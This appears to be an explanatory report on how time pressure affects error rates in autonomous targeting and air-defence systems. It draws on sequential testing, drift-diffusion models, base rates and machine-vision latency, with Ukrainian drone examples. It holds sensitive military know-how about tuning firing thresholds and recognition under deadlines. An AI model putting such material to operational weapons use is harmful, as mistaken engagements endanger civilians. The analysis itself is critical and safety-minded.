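# Speed and accuracy in autonomous targeting and response systems

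## What happens between detecting an object and firing on it

Autonomous targeting and response systems are weapons and supporting software that carry out some or all of the steps between detecting an object and using force against it. They range from air-defence batteries that can fire at a missile without waiting for an order to programs that propose targets to headquarters staff. They don't have to use artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some classifications include landmines. Newer systems mostly depend on machine learning, which lets a computer recognise vehicles or aircraft in a camera image after training on many examples.

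Most of these systems work against a deadline, because an incoming missile will arrive or a targeted truck will drive away. A system with seconds to act can gather less evidence, do less computing and get less human review than one with hours. It may make more mistakes as a result, depending on which steps are rushed.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one object. Suppose a small object is flying towards an airfield. A radar or camera detects it by picking it out from the background. The defence then tracks it by joining successive sightings into one path, and classifies it as, for example, a bird, a light aeroplane or a propeller-driven drone. It must also identify whether the object belongs to a friend, an enemy or a civilian, because all three may fly the same model of drone. A person or a program then decides whether to fire. If the decision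 is to fire, the weapon engages the object, and someone assesses whether it needs a second shot.

Armed forces divide the sequence in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the attack. An autonomous weapon operates in the mission phase. Software that advises a staff can also help draw up the target lists, so a target may be identified long before anyone launches a weapon.

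Each step can produce false positives, in which the system treats an object as a valid target when it is not one, and false negatives, in which it fails to recognise a valid target or a real threat. At detection, the system can mistake a flock of birds for an aircraft or miss a drone hidden in clutter low over the trees. Tracking can fail when two paths cross and the software attaches one object's history to the other, so that a correct identification ends up on the wrong aircraft. For classification and identification, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists judgements at the limits of present technology, such as telling a wrecked enemy vehicle from a working one, or a friend from a foe. Enemy deception also causes errors. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, which invite false positives, and heat-masking cloaks,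 which produce false negatives.

The later steps can also go wrong. A decision to fire can be wrong even when the identification is right, for instance because civilians are standing next to a real target. In the assessment, a target can be wrongly recorded as destroyed, or a wreck can be mistaken for a working target and fired on again.

A false positive at an early step still has to get past every later one, and a better image or an attentive person may catch it. A false negative at detection ends the sequence, since nobody reviews an object that never appeared on the screen. Dropping the later checks to save time therefore mostly removes protection against false positives. (How much evidence each step should require before it passes an object on, its threshold, is a question of its own.)

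### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first usable observation and the last moment when action is still possible. Suppose the airfield's defenders can first recognise an object when it is 2 km away. If it approaches at 50 m/s, about the speed of a propeller-driven attack drone, it arrives after 40 seconds, while at 250 m/s it arrives after 8 seconds.

Neither figure is the time budget yet, because the defenders' own response takes time. Let *R* be the distance at which they can recognise the object, *v* its closing speed, *r* the distance at which they must have stopped it, and *t* the time their weapon needs from the order to its effect. Then

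time budget = (*R* − *r*) / *v* − *t*

If *r* is 250 m and *t* is 5 seconds, both values invented for this example, the slow object leaves 30 seconds for the decision and the fast one leaves 2. The fast object is five times as fast but leaves only one-fifteenth of the time to decide, because the same 5 seconds are subtracted in both cases.

Latency, the delay between an event and a system's output about it, uses up part of the remaining time. One second of latency is a small part of a 30-second budget but half of a 2-second one. Earlier recognition helps proportionally more when time is shortest. If the defenders can recognise the object at 4 km, the budget grows from 30 seconds to 70 against the slow object and from 2 seconds to 10 against the fast one. The budget depends on the distance at which the defenders can tell what the object is, though radar may have shown it as an unidentified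 dot for much longer.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system engages a target only after a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself unless a supervisor stops it. The veto window is the time the supervisor has to stop an engagement after the system signals it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises individual engagements.

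When time is short, the person may respond too late. A system with a human in the loop then lets the object through, which tends to produce false negatives. A system with a human on the loop fires, which leaves false positives uncorrected.

The American military uses different terms. Its main rule on the subject, the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (quoted in Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command*, 2023). The Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons engage only targets or groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates these with a human in the loop, and the Pentagon's "operator-supervised" weapons with a human on the loop. The comparison comes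 from outside the Pentagon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the directive's earlier edition, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

These labels describe how people operate a weapon at least as much as the weapon itself. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target without the operator. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator still had to make the final decision on each target.

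The effect of a false positive also depends on whether the system attacks on its own or advises a person. As Blanchard and Bruun explain, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Its false positives cause harm only if that person believes them and acts on them.

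### What armed forces were using in late 2026

Air and missile defence systems have the least time to respond, as little as a few seconds for weapons that fire only at close range. The Patriot, which has an auto-fire mode, reaches much further but belongs to the same category. So does Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, its design lets it destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The American directive allows supervised weapons of this kind for urgent defence against saturation attacks, in which more objects arrive than the defenders can deal with one by one.

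Drones that recognise targets in the last stage of flight have become common in Ukraine. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis TFL-1, which the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law builds and dozens of Ukrainian units use. A pilot flew the drone towards an old car on a dirt road, selected the car on his screen, and let go of the control stick when a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The drone flew the rest of the way by itself. Its onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres, which would take 20 seconds at 25 m/s. A person has already identified the target by then, so the machine only has to keep tracking it. It can still lose the target, switch to a neighbouring object, or carry on when a civilian car pulls up alongside.

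Such guidance is cheap. Steckler puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $300 a drone, and cites a March 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This improvement does not affect whether the pilot chose the right target. Strikes also remain imprecise, and most small piloted drones in the war are still only as effective as their pilots.

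Drones that choose the target as well are much rarer, though not new. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, an easier task than most because few other objects give off such a signal. Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian drone, the V2U, can also find and attack targets by itself, and a wider range of them. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish test in which the drone chose its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn.

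Coordinated groups of drones are the disputed case. A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another and adapt as a group, not just many machines used at once. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, set a stricter standard. They imagine two forces of 500 drones. In the first, the drones fly scripted formations under a single operator, and each attacks whatever enemy is near it. In the second, the drones maintain a shared picture of the battle and assign one drone to each target. They continue to do this when jamming cuts them off from headquarters, and they have no leader whose loss would stop them. Bates and Quick count only the second force as a swarm, and in August 2025 they had seen no evidence of one anywhere.

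Fink and Westlake (2026) wrote in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that software from the firm Swarmer had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. In the arrangement they describe, software works out which drone is best placed to continue, and an operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage.

Both pairs have a commercial interest. Bates runs a start-up that licenses the kind of software she finds missing. Fink co-founded Swarmer, which had revenue of $310,000 in 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Swarmer to acquire some intellectual property of drone maker Vataga Drone*. That is little money for a technology in mass use, though it does not show how many missions flew with the software. The weaker point in the claim is the word "supported", which does not make clear how many of those missions involved any coordination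 between drones.

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), from a Ukrainian military news site, is more helpful because it separates coordination from numbers. Russia launches large salvos of hundreds of attack drones, but the drones generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets in flight. Ukraine has drones that divide roles among themselves and react to losses, in groups of about three, eight or twenty-five. Neither country has combined this coordination with large numbers. Steckler likewise calls swarming immature, and quotes the head of The Fourth Law, who in January 2026 called the state of swarming "overstated".

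Later announcements do little to change this. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, reports eight weeks of army experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft and further trials through 2027. *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes one person handling many cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator flies each drone by hand in the final minutes. By the broader definition, small swarms have probably been used in combat by now, and large ones have not. Even the small groups probably do not meet Bates and Quick's stricter definition, because an operator still sets their mission and approves their targets.

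Staffs make heavy use of decision-support software, and the time available can range from minutes to days. Ukraine's Avengers platform can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, and people then validate the results. According to an official cited by Steckler, image recognition raised the pace of the American Maven Smart System from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, which is far below the quoted pace.

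### Why armed forces want speed

Incoming fire is the clearest reason to act quickly. Defenders who approve each interception individually can run out of time in a saturation attack, and The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval may then lead to more deaths than supervised autonomy would. It gives no figures for this, but Russia does mix decoys with its armed drones to overload defences, and its newer jet-powered models leave even less time to respond. Attackers also face deadlines when their targets move. In an example from Just Security, reconnaissance finds a tank formation twenty minutes before a brigade launches its drones, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive.

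Jamming is a reason for autonomy more than for speed. It cuts the radio link between drone and pilot without changing the time available, so a drone that can finish the flight alone can still reach its target. A growing number of drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that Russian systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days, so a defender who refuses to use AI for decisions has lost. Azhnyuk sells such systems. He also compares the time a machine takes to calculate with the time a human takes to make a whole decision, including collecting evidence, which a machine has to do too.

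### Three things that "speed" can mean

Much of the argument about haste runs together fast computation, a short time for observation, and a high rate of engagements.

Faster computation can make a system more accurate by lowering latency. For the object moving at 250 m/s in the example above, cutting latency from 1 second to 0.1 seconds increases the time available for observation from 1 second to 1.9 seconds. The exception is when the speed comes from using a simpler program. Small drones cannot carry the computers that the best recognition software needs, and Steckler reports that the top detection models for onboard devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Limits on weight and power cause that loss, and a better chip would reduce it.

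A short observation time reduces accuracy more directly, because the system must classify the object from fewer images, often taken from further away. The object's distance and closing speed usually limit the observation time, but sometimes a commander chooses to shorten it, for example by setting a defence to fire at first recognition when there is time to observe for another ten seconds.

When the rate of engagements is high, a staff may have days in which to strike a particular building but almost no time to examine it, because all the targets compete for the same reviewers. Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds around the clock, and 5,000 a day is one every 17 seconds. Twenty analysts who divided 5,000 a day among themselves and never took a break would have less than six minutes for each target. More proposals also produce more errors, even if the error rate stays the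 same. If one proposal in a hundred is a false positive, 100 proposals a day contain one and 5,000 contain 50. Devitt treats responsibility for many systems running in parallel as a separate problem from responsibility for fast ones. The remedies also differ, because adding analysts can give each target more review time when the rate is high but doesn't help when a decision must be made within two seconds.

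## Why less evidence means more errors

A system that watches an object for longer usually collects more evidence about it, and more evidence usually means fewer mistakes. Statistical theory describes how quickly the errors fall, how high a system should set its threshold for committing to an answer, and when watching longer doesn't help. Much of this theory builds on a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

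### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

According to the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis*, sequential analysis came out of the testing of military equipment during the Second World War. An inspector who fixes the number of items in advance keeps testing even when the first few provide enough evidence to decide. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a method in which the inspector weighs the evidence after every item and stops as soon as it is strong enough.

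The same method works for an object approaching an airfield. Suppose camera software labels each image "drone" or "bird" and is right two times in three, whichever the object is. The likelihood ratio of a reading is its probability if the object is a drone, divided by its probability if the object is a bird. That is 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2, for a "drone" reading, and 1/2 for a "bird" reading. The system adds up the logarithms of these ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so each "drone" reading adds 0.69 to a running total and each "bird" reading subtracts 0.69. It keeps collecting images until the total reaches either an upper threshold, where it labels the object a drone, or a lower one, where it labels the object a bird.

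The thresholds follow from the error rates that the user will tolerate. If α is the tolerated rate of false positives and β the tolerated rate of false negatives, Wald's approximation is

upper threshold = ln((1 − β)/α), lower threshold = ln(β/(1 − α))

With both error rates set at 5 percent, the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94, so the system stops once it has five more readings of one kind than of the other. Those five extra readings add up to 3.47, slightly past the threshold, which lowers the actual error rate to 3 percent. The system needs 14 images on average. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the formulas behind these figures and reports that a test with the number of images fixed in advance needs 23 to get both error rates below 5 percent.

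Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the object is a drone or a bird. The MIT notes call this result "unexpectedly strong", since one might expect another test to identify birds with fewer observations by using more on drones.

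The saving is only an average, though. In the example, about one object in eight is still undecided after 23 images, when the fixed test would already have finished. Wald's test has no time limit, which is a problem for a system with a deadline.

The proof also assumes that there are exactly two possibilities for what the object is, that the object does not change from one to the other, and that the system knows how often each reading occurs under both. It also assumes that the readings are independent, so that a mistake about one image does not make a mistake about the next more likely. Targeting can violate any of these assumptions. Images that take varying amounts of time to collect are less of a problem. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, found that if the time an observation takes becomes known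 only once it has arrived, the trade-off between time and error is the same as if every observation took the average time.

### The drift-diffusion model

If the images arrive very quickly and each carries very little evidence, the running total no longer moves in steps but wanders continuously. The drift-diffusion model describes this movement. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed it in the 1970s to explain how long people take over simple decisions, and Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, worked out its mathematics in detail. In a short time *dt* the total *x* changes by

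*dx* = *A dt* + *c dW*

The drift *A* is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up. The noise *c* is the size of the random fluctuations *dW* around that average. The total starts at zero, and the system gives the correct answer if *x* reaches the threshold *z* first and the wrong answer if it reaches −*z* first. This leads to two formulas:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*Az*/*c*²))

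mean decision time = (*z*/*A*) · tanh(*Az*/*c*²)

The term exp(2*Az*/*c*²) gives the odds that the chosen answer is correct when the decision is made. At odds of 19 to 1, one answer in 20 is wrong.

The table shows the formulas' results for *A* = *c* = 1, with time in seconds. Its last column gives the error rate of a system that has to answer at exactly the time shown, however strong its evidence is by then. This rate is Φ(−(*A*/*c*)√*T*), where *T* is the cut-off time and Φ(*y*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *y*.

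| Threshold *z* | Error rate | Mean decision time | Error rate with a fixed cut-off at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 s | 32% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 s | 19% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.36 s | 12% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 s | 8.2% |

The gains in accuracy shrink as the threshold rises. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds about half a second and cuts the error rate by 15 percentage points. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds slightly more than that and cuts the error rate by only 3 points. Those 3 points still matter if the system handles many objects. At 5,000 labels a day, they reduce the number of wrong labels from about 237 to about 90.

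A fixed cut-off does worse because it spends the same time on every object. A system with a threshold decides clear cases early and spends the time it saves on unclear ones. A system with a fixed cut-off would need 4.4 seconds per object to reduce its error rate to 1.8 percent, compared with an average of 1.93 seconds for a system with a threshold.

Speed trades off against accuracy only when the quality of the evidence is fixed. If a better camera doubles the drift from 1 to 2 and the threshold stays at 1, the error rate falls from 12 percent to 1.8 percent, and the mean decision time falls from 0.76 seconds to 0.48. A faster system can therefore also be more accurate, as long as its speed comes from clearer evidence and not from a lower threshold.

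### The cost of waiting

How high the threshold should be depends on how much harm waiting could do. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) discusses this question for self-driving cars. One of a car's cameras may pick up a pedestrian before another does, and the car's computers need time to reconcile the two views. If they wait until every disagreement is resolved, the car may hit the pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to choose a level of accuracy that is good enough to act on.

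The drift-diffusion model turns this choice into a calculation. Suppose the aim is to minimise the total cost of errors and delay, and that one error costs as much as *q* seconds of waiting. Bogacz and colleagues give a condition for the best threshold, which the psychologist Ward Edwards derived in 1965. When *A* and *c* are both 1, it simplifies to

*q* = 2*z* + sinh(2*z*)

If an error is as bad as 5.6 seconds of delay, the best threshold is 1, which means accepting an error rate of 12 percent. If an error is as bad as 31 seconds of delay, more than five times as long, the best threshold only doubles to 2.

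The best threshold is also low at both extremes of difficulty. When the evidence is very clear, a small amount is enough to decide accurately. When the drift is zero, the evidence is worthless and waiting only wastes time, so the best policy is to guess immediately. That policy suits a laboratory task in which a person has to press one of two buttons, but a weapon that cannot identify an object can hold its fire instead of guessing.

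### Deadlines

The penalty for waiting jumps when a deadline passes. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu calculated the best policy for a decision-maker who is penalized slightly for each unit of time and more heavily for missing the deadline. The two thresholds should start apart and move towards each other until they meet. Early on, the system should answer only if the evidence is strong. Near the end it should accept weaker evidence, and at the last opportunity it should choose whichever answer is more probable. The result also covers uncertain deadlines, such as when the defenders don't know an object's exact speed.

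Under a deadline, the best policy produces more errors among late decisions than among early ones, so this pattern does not mean the system is malfunctioning. In *Time-varying decision boundaries*, Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) found that the best threshold can change over time even without a deadline, if some cases are harder than others and the decision-maker doesn't know which kind it faces. An object that is still ambiguous after a long look is probably a hard case, and another second of watching may not resolve it.

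Frazier and Yu's result assumes that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as a wrong answer. They consider this reasonable in most circumstances, but it is doubtful for some weapons. It is reasonable for an airfield under attack, where a missed deadline can mean that a missile hits. But if a drone hunting a truck on a road with civilian traffic runs out of time, the truck gets away and someone may find it again tomorrow, whereas a wrong choice may kill a family. Frazier and Yu note that when missing the deadline is so much less harmful than a wrong answer, the thresholds may move apart instead, so that the system should let time run out unless the evidence is very good.

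The error rate also depends on what the system does when time runs out. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) describes a one-sided version of Wald's test, with only an upper threshold. The system acts if the evidence reaches the threshold and otherwise keeps watching, possibly for ever. If it fires only when the evidence favours "target" by 20 to 1, the chance that it ever fires on a given non-target is at most 1 in 20, however long it watches.

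With *A* and *c* again at 1, such a system recognises 95 percent of targets and fires at 4.8 percent of non-targets if it has 4 seconds. With only 1 second, it recognises 43 percent of targets and fires at 2.2 percent of non-targets. The shorter time limit more than halves the false positive rate because fewer objects of either kind reach the threshold in time. By contrast, a system that must label every object after 1 second mislabels 16 percent of targets and 16 percent of non-targets.

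Whoever sets a weapon's firing threshold and default action decides which kind of error haste will produce. If the threshold stays the same and the default is to hold fire, a shorter time budget causes false negatives (missed targets). It causes additional false positives (firing at the wrong objects) if the system lowers its threshold to meet the deadline or fires by default when time runs out.

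### What each kind of error costs

False negatives and false positives are seldom equally bad, though this section has treated them that way so far. For a warship under missile attack, a false negative may lead to a hundred deaths, while a false positive may waste an interceptor on a decoy. If airliners use the same airspace, a false positive may kill more people than the missile would.

To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a system should treat an object as a target only if

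likelihood ratio of the evidence > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative)

where *p* is the base rate, the share of valid targets among all the objects the system examines. Say that 5 percent of the objects are valid targets. If the two errors cost the same, the evidence has to favour "target" by more than 19 to 1. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the requirement rises to 190 to 1. If a false negative is ten times as bad, evidence of 1.9 to 1 is enough, and the system should fire at objects that have only about a 9 percent chance of being targets.

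Mathematics cannot determine how serious each kind of error is. The abstract of Wald (1945), *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, leaves the investigator to decide which risks of a wrong decision to accept. In a weapon, someone makes this choice when setting the threshold, even if nobody has written down how many missed targets would be as bad as one attack on a civilian. Calling a system "95 percent accurate" hides the choice, because the figure doesn't show how many of the errors are missed targets and how many are attacks on civilians.

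### Base rates and precision

The base rate enters the drift-diffusion model as a head start. Before a system has seen anything, a rare kind of target is already improbable, so Bogacz and colleagues move the starting point of the total from zero to

*x*₀ = (*c*²/2*A*) · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

With a base rate of 5 percent and *A* = *c* = 1, the starting point is −1.47. If the thresholds are at +1.5 and −1.5, the total starts almost at the "not a target" threshold and needs a lot of evidence to reach the "target" threshold. If the thresholds are at +1 and −1, the starting point is already past the lower threshold, so the best policy is to label everything a non-target without gathering any evidence. The starting point moves further from zero as the evidence gets weaker. A system with a poor view of an object should therefore rely more on how common targets are in the area, and it needs an accurate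 figure for this.

Ignoring the base rate, the share of objects that are valid targets, makes a system look far more reliable than it is. For example, a system might examine 1,000 objects, of which 50 are valid targets. If it recognises 95 percent of the targets and wrongly labels 5 percent of the other objects as targets, it will produce on average 47.5 correct target labels (95 percent of 50) and 47.5 false ones (5 percent of 950). Its precision, the share of objects labelled as targets that are targets, is therefore 50 percent, although it classifies 95 percent of all objects correctly.

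Precision improves quickly when the false positive rate falls. At 1 percent, the system produces 9.5 false labels alongside the 47.5 correct ones, so about one label in six is wrong. Better detection hardly helps. If the system found all 50 targets but had a false positive rate of 5 percent, nearly half its labels would still be wrong.

The system's precision also depends on where it is used. On a stretch of front where half of all vehicles are valid targets, the original version, with its 5 percent false positives, would produce 475 correct labels and 25 false ones, a precision of 95 percent. In a town where one vehicle in twenty is a target, the same software's precision would drop to 50 percent. Users in the town who relied on a test report from the front would trust the system far too much.

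Cutting the false positive rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would take the system only a little more time on average. In the drift-diffusion model with *A* = *c* = 1, it takes 1.33 seconds per object to reach 5 percent for both errors. To reach 1 percent false positives while still recognising 95 percent of targets, it needs an average of 1.46 seconds for a non-target and 2.09 seconds for a real target. Since most of the objects are non-targets, the average over all 1,000 rises only from 1.33 seconds to 1.49, while the share of target labels that are wrong falls from one in two to one in six. But each real target takes 0.76 seconds longer, against 0.13 seconds for a non-target, and delays on real targets do the most harm to a defence under attack.

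More time improves precision only if someone uses it to raise the threshold, so that the system requires more evidence before firing. At a base rate of 5 percent, the system from the previous example, which fires only at 20 to 1, would be right in about 51 percent of its engagements whether it had 1 second or 4. With the threshold unchanged, the additional time lets through more targets and more non-targets in the same proportion.

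### When waiting does not help

All of these gains come from averaging out random noise. Some errors are not random, and they remain however long the system watches.

Repeated observations can share the same flaw. If a tractor looks like a missile launcher from a camera's angle, every frame will show the same misleading shape. Bogacz and colleagues model a version of this by letting the drift vary from case to case, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. When the drift is negative, evidence builds up steadily for the wrong answer, so the error rate can never fall below Φ(−*m*/*s*), the share of cases with negative drift. They introduced the variation to account for differences between trials in human experiments, but the same arithmetic applies to a sensor that gives consistently misleading readings of some objects.

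If *m* = 1, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the error rate with a fixed cut-off is 19 percent after 1 second, 7.9 percent after 4 seconds and 3.7 percent after 16 seconds, and it never falls below 2.3 percent. Without the variation in drift, it would reach 2.3 percent after 4 seconds and practically zero after 16. A developer who measured only the first second would see little difference between the two cases (19 percent against 16) and would greatly overestimate how much a longer look reduces errors.

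Shared flaws also make a system overconfident. In the example with drones and birds, five "drone" readings in a row gave odds of 32 to 1. If all five come from nearly identical frames, taken within a fraction of a second, they contain hardly more evidence than one frame, and the true odds are about 2 to 1. The system reports a 3 percent risk of error when the real risk is 33 percent. Faster cameras make this mistake easier to make because they produce more frames per second but no more independent views.

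A list of categories can also be wrong. Wald's test assumes that one of its two possibilities is true. Suppose that the object near the airfield is a hobbyist's model aeroplane, which the software was not built to recognise, and that it produces a "drone" reading 60 percent of the time. A system that stops at a lead of five readings will label it a drone in 88 percent of cases. If operators worried about errors raise the required lead to ten, that share rises to 98 percent. The extra readings show only that the object looks more like a drone than a bird. To benefit from them, the system would need "something else" among its possible answers.

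Deception works in a similar way, except that the enemy chooses the evidence. A good inflatable tank looks real to an ordinary camera, and each further image makes the system more confident that it is real. An hour of these images is little more useful than a minute of them. Waiting helps if it brings a different kind of evidence, such as a heat sensor reading that shows a cold engine in a vehicle that has supposedly just stopped.

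Finally, the right answer may change while the system is collecting evidence. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, but the system's running total still includes evidence from before the surrender. Suppose each reading classifies a soldier as "fighting" or "not fighting", again with two in three correct, and the system fires when "fighting" readings lead by five. If the soldier surrenders when the lead is four, the system will still fire in about half of all cases. If it had restarted its count at the moment of surrender, it would have fired in 3 percent.

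A system can detect changes sooner by giving less weight to old evidence, but it then loses accuracy on everything that hasn't changed. Bogacz and colleagues analyse a model in which the accumulated evidence fades. With *A* = *c* = 1, if an observation keeps only 37 percent of its weight after 1 second, the error rate at a fixed cut-off never falls below 7.9 percent, however long the system observes. If the same fading takes 4 seconds, the minimum error rate is 0.2 percent, but the system is slower to detect a surrender.

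The age of the evidence at the moment of impact matters as much as the amount. The Lupynis drone described earlier can fly itself for roughly the last 20 seconds. Even if the pilot studied the target carefully before handing over control, a person can still raise his hands to surrender in that time. A longer look before launch would not detect the surrender. Responding to it requires another look shortly before impact and a way to call off the attack.

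## How machine recognition performs under a deadline

A final image before impact helps only if the machine can label it in time. Labelling the image takes several steps, and each can add delay, error or both. Most public measurements of these steps come from self-driving cars and other civilian robots. Like a weapon, a self-driving car has to recognise moving objects within a fraction of a second, using a computer small enough to carry on board.

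### From the sensor to the label

Recognition software works on pixels, and a distant object covers few of them. The table assumes a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view. It shows how large a car 5 m long and 1.5 m high appears from the side at different distances, and how long the camera would take to reach the car at 25 m/s.

| Distance | Size in the image (pixels) | Pixels on the car | Time until arrival |
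|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 × 1 | 5 | 80 s |
| 1 km | 8 × 2.5 | 21 | 40 s |
| 300 m | 28 × 8 | 230 | 12 s |
| 100 m | 83 × 25 | 2,070 | 4 s |

Waiting until an approaching camera has closed from 1 km to 300 m takes 28 seconds and yields eleven times as many pixels on the car. The camera gets most of its evidence near the end of the approach, whereas the formulas in the previous section assumed a steady rate. A system that has to decide at 1 km therefore has fewer images, and they are the worst ones. A lens with a narrower view would put more pixels on the car but show less of its surroundings. Enlarging the picture on a screen adds no detail.

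If this camera turns at 30 degrees a second with its shutter open for a hundredth of a second, everything in view blurs across about 9 pixels, which is the whole length of the car at 1 km and a third of its length at 300 m. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but lets in less light, so the image becomes grainier.

The software also has to fit the computer on board. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that machine learning is easier to put on a drone when the task is specific and predictable and needs little processing power or memory. Ukrainian firms train small models on small sets of images so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can update them quickly, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.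 But a small set of images leaves out more of what a drone may encounter. Many drones still use analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution.

A system can be much slower than its detector's advertised speed suggests, because the recognition network may account for only a small part of the delay. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) timed the steps on an uncrewed boat that collects floating waste. The whole sequence took 248 milliseconds on average, of which the network took 43. Most of the rest went into a step called extraction. A network twice as fast would have shortened the total by 9 percent.

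In 248 milliseconds a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 3.7 m, most of a car's length. The boat largely avoids this problem because it treats the waste as stationary and corrects for its own movement with accurate satellite positioning. The same correction would work for a parked truck but not a moving one.

Autonomous cars also have trouble meeting their deadlines. In *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), optimised software on the vehicle's own computer managed about five updates a second, half the rate needed to meet the usual target of 100 milliseconds. The optimisation included quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and cuts computing time with little loss of accuracy. The paper proposes sending some of the work to a remote computer, but this needs a radio link that a drone can't count on in an area with heavy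 jamming.

Published speeds are also hard to compare. *SPARK* (2026), a paper on driverless racing cars, points out that the driving benchmark nuScenes leaves latency out of its scores, and that researchers rarely time their programs on identical hardware. Some detectors process 100 scans a second, but only over a small area. Many of these programs divide the ground around the car into a grid. Doubling the grid's reach in every direction quadruples the number of cells to process, so seeing further takes more computing time as well as more pixels.

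Many systems accept an object only after recognising it in several consecutive frames, to reduce momentary mistakes. Suppose a program mistakes a bush for a vehicle in 5 percent of frames and recognises a real vehicle in 90 percent. If mistakes in different frames were independent, requiring three frames in a row would cut the chance of accepting the bush on a given try from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000, but the program would miss 27 percent of real vehicles on the first try. The real protection against false recognition is weaker, because consecutive frames look much alike. Waiting for the third frame adds 0.07 seconds at 30 frames a second and 0.4 seconds at five.

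### Streaming perception

An ordinary benchmark gives a detector as long as it needs to process an image, then compares its output with that image. Li, Wang and Ramanan's *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) argues that the scene has already changed by the time a slow detector finishes. The paper proposes streaming accuracy, which compares the detector's latest available output at each moment with the scene at that moment. While the detector is still processing, its previous output is scored and becomes increasingly out of date.

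A detector draws a box around each object, and benchmarks commonly accept the box if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area that the two cover together. A box of the right size can therefore be off to the side by up to a third of the object's width. A car 60 pixels wide that crosses the image at 300 pixels a second moves 10 pixels in 33 milliseconds, or one frame of ordinary video. A box drawn at the car's earlier position still has a 71 percent overlap by this measure, so it counts as correct.

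After 100 milliseconds the car has moved 30 pixels, and the detector's box overlaps the car's current position by only 33 percent. The streaming benchmark records two errors, a false positive where the car was and a false negative where it is. The detector gets no credit for this car, even if its box fit perfectly in the original image and would have earned full marks on an ordinary benchmark.

The size of the drop depends mainly on whether the detector finishes processing each frame before the next arrives. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) compares ordinary and streaming scores on Argoverse-HD, a collection of street videos. When a detector is slower than the camera, its output for the first frame may be ready only in time for the third. The benchmark scores that output against the third frame, and the detector skips the second. A detector that keeps up with the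 camera is always just one frame behind. One such detector, YOLOX, still kept up when it received larger images, so the gap between its two scores did not widen with image size.

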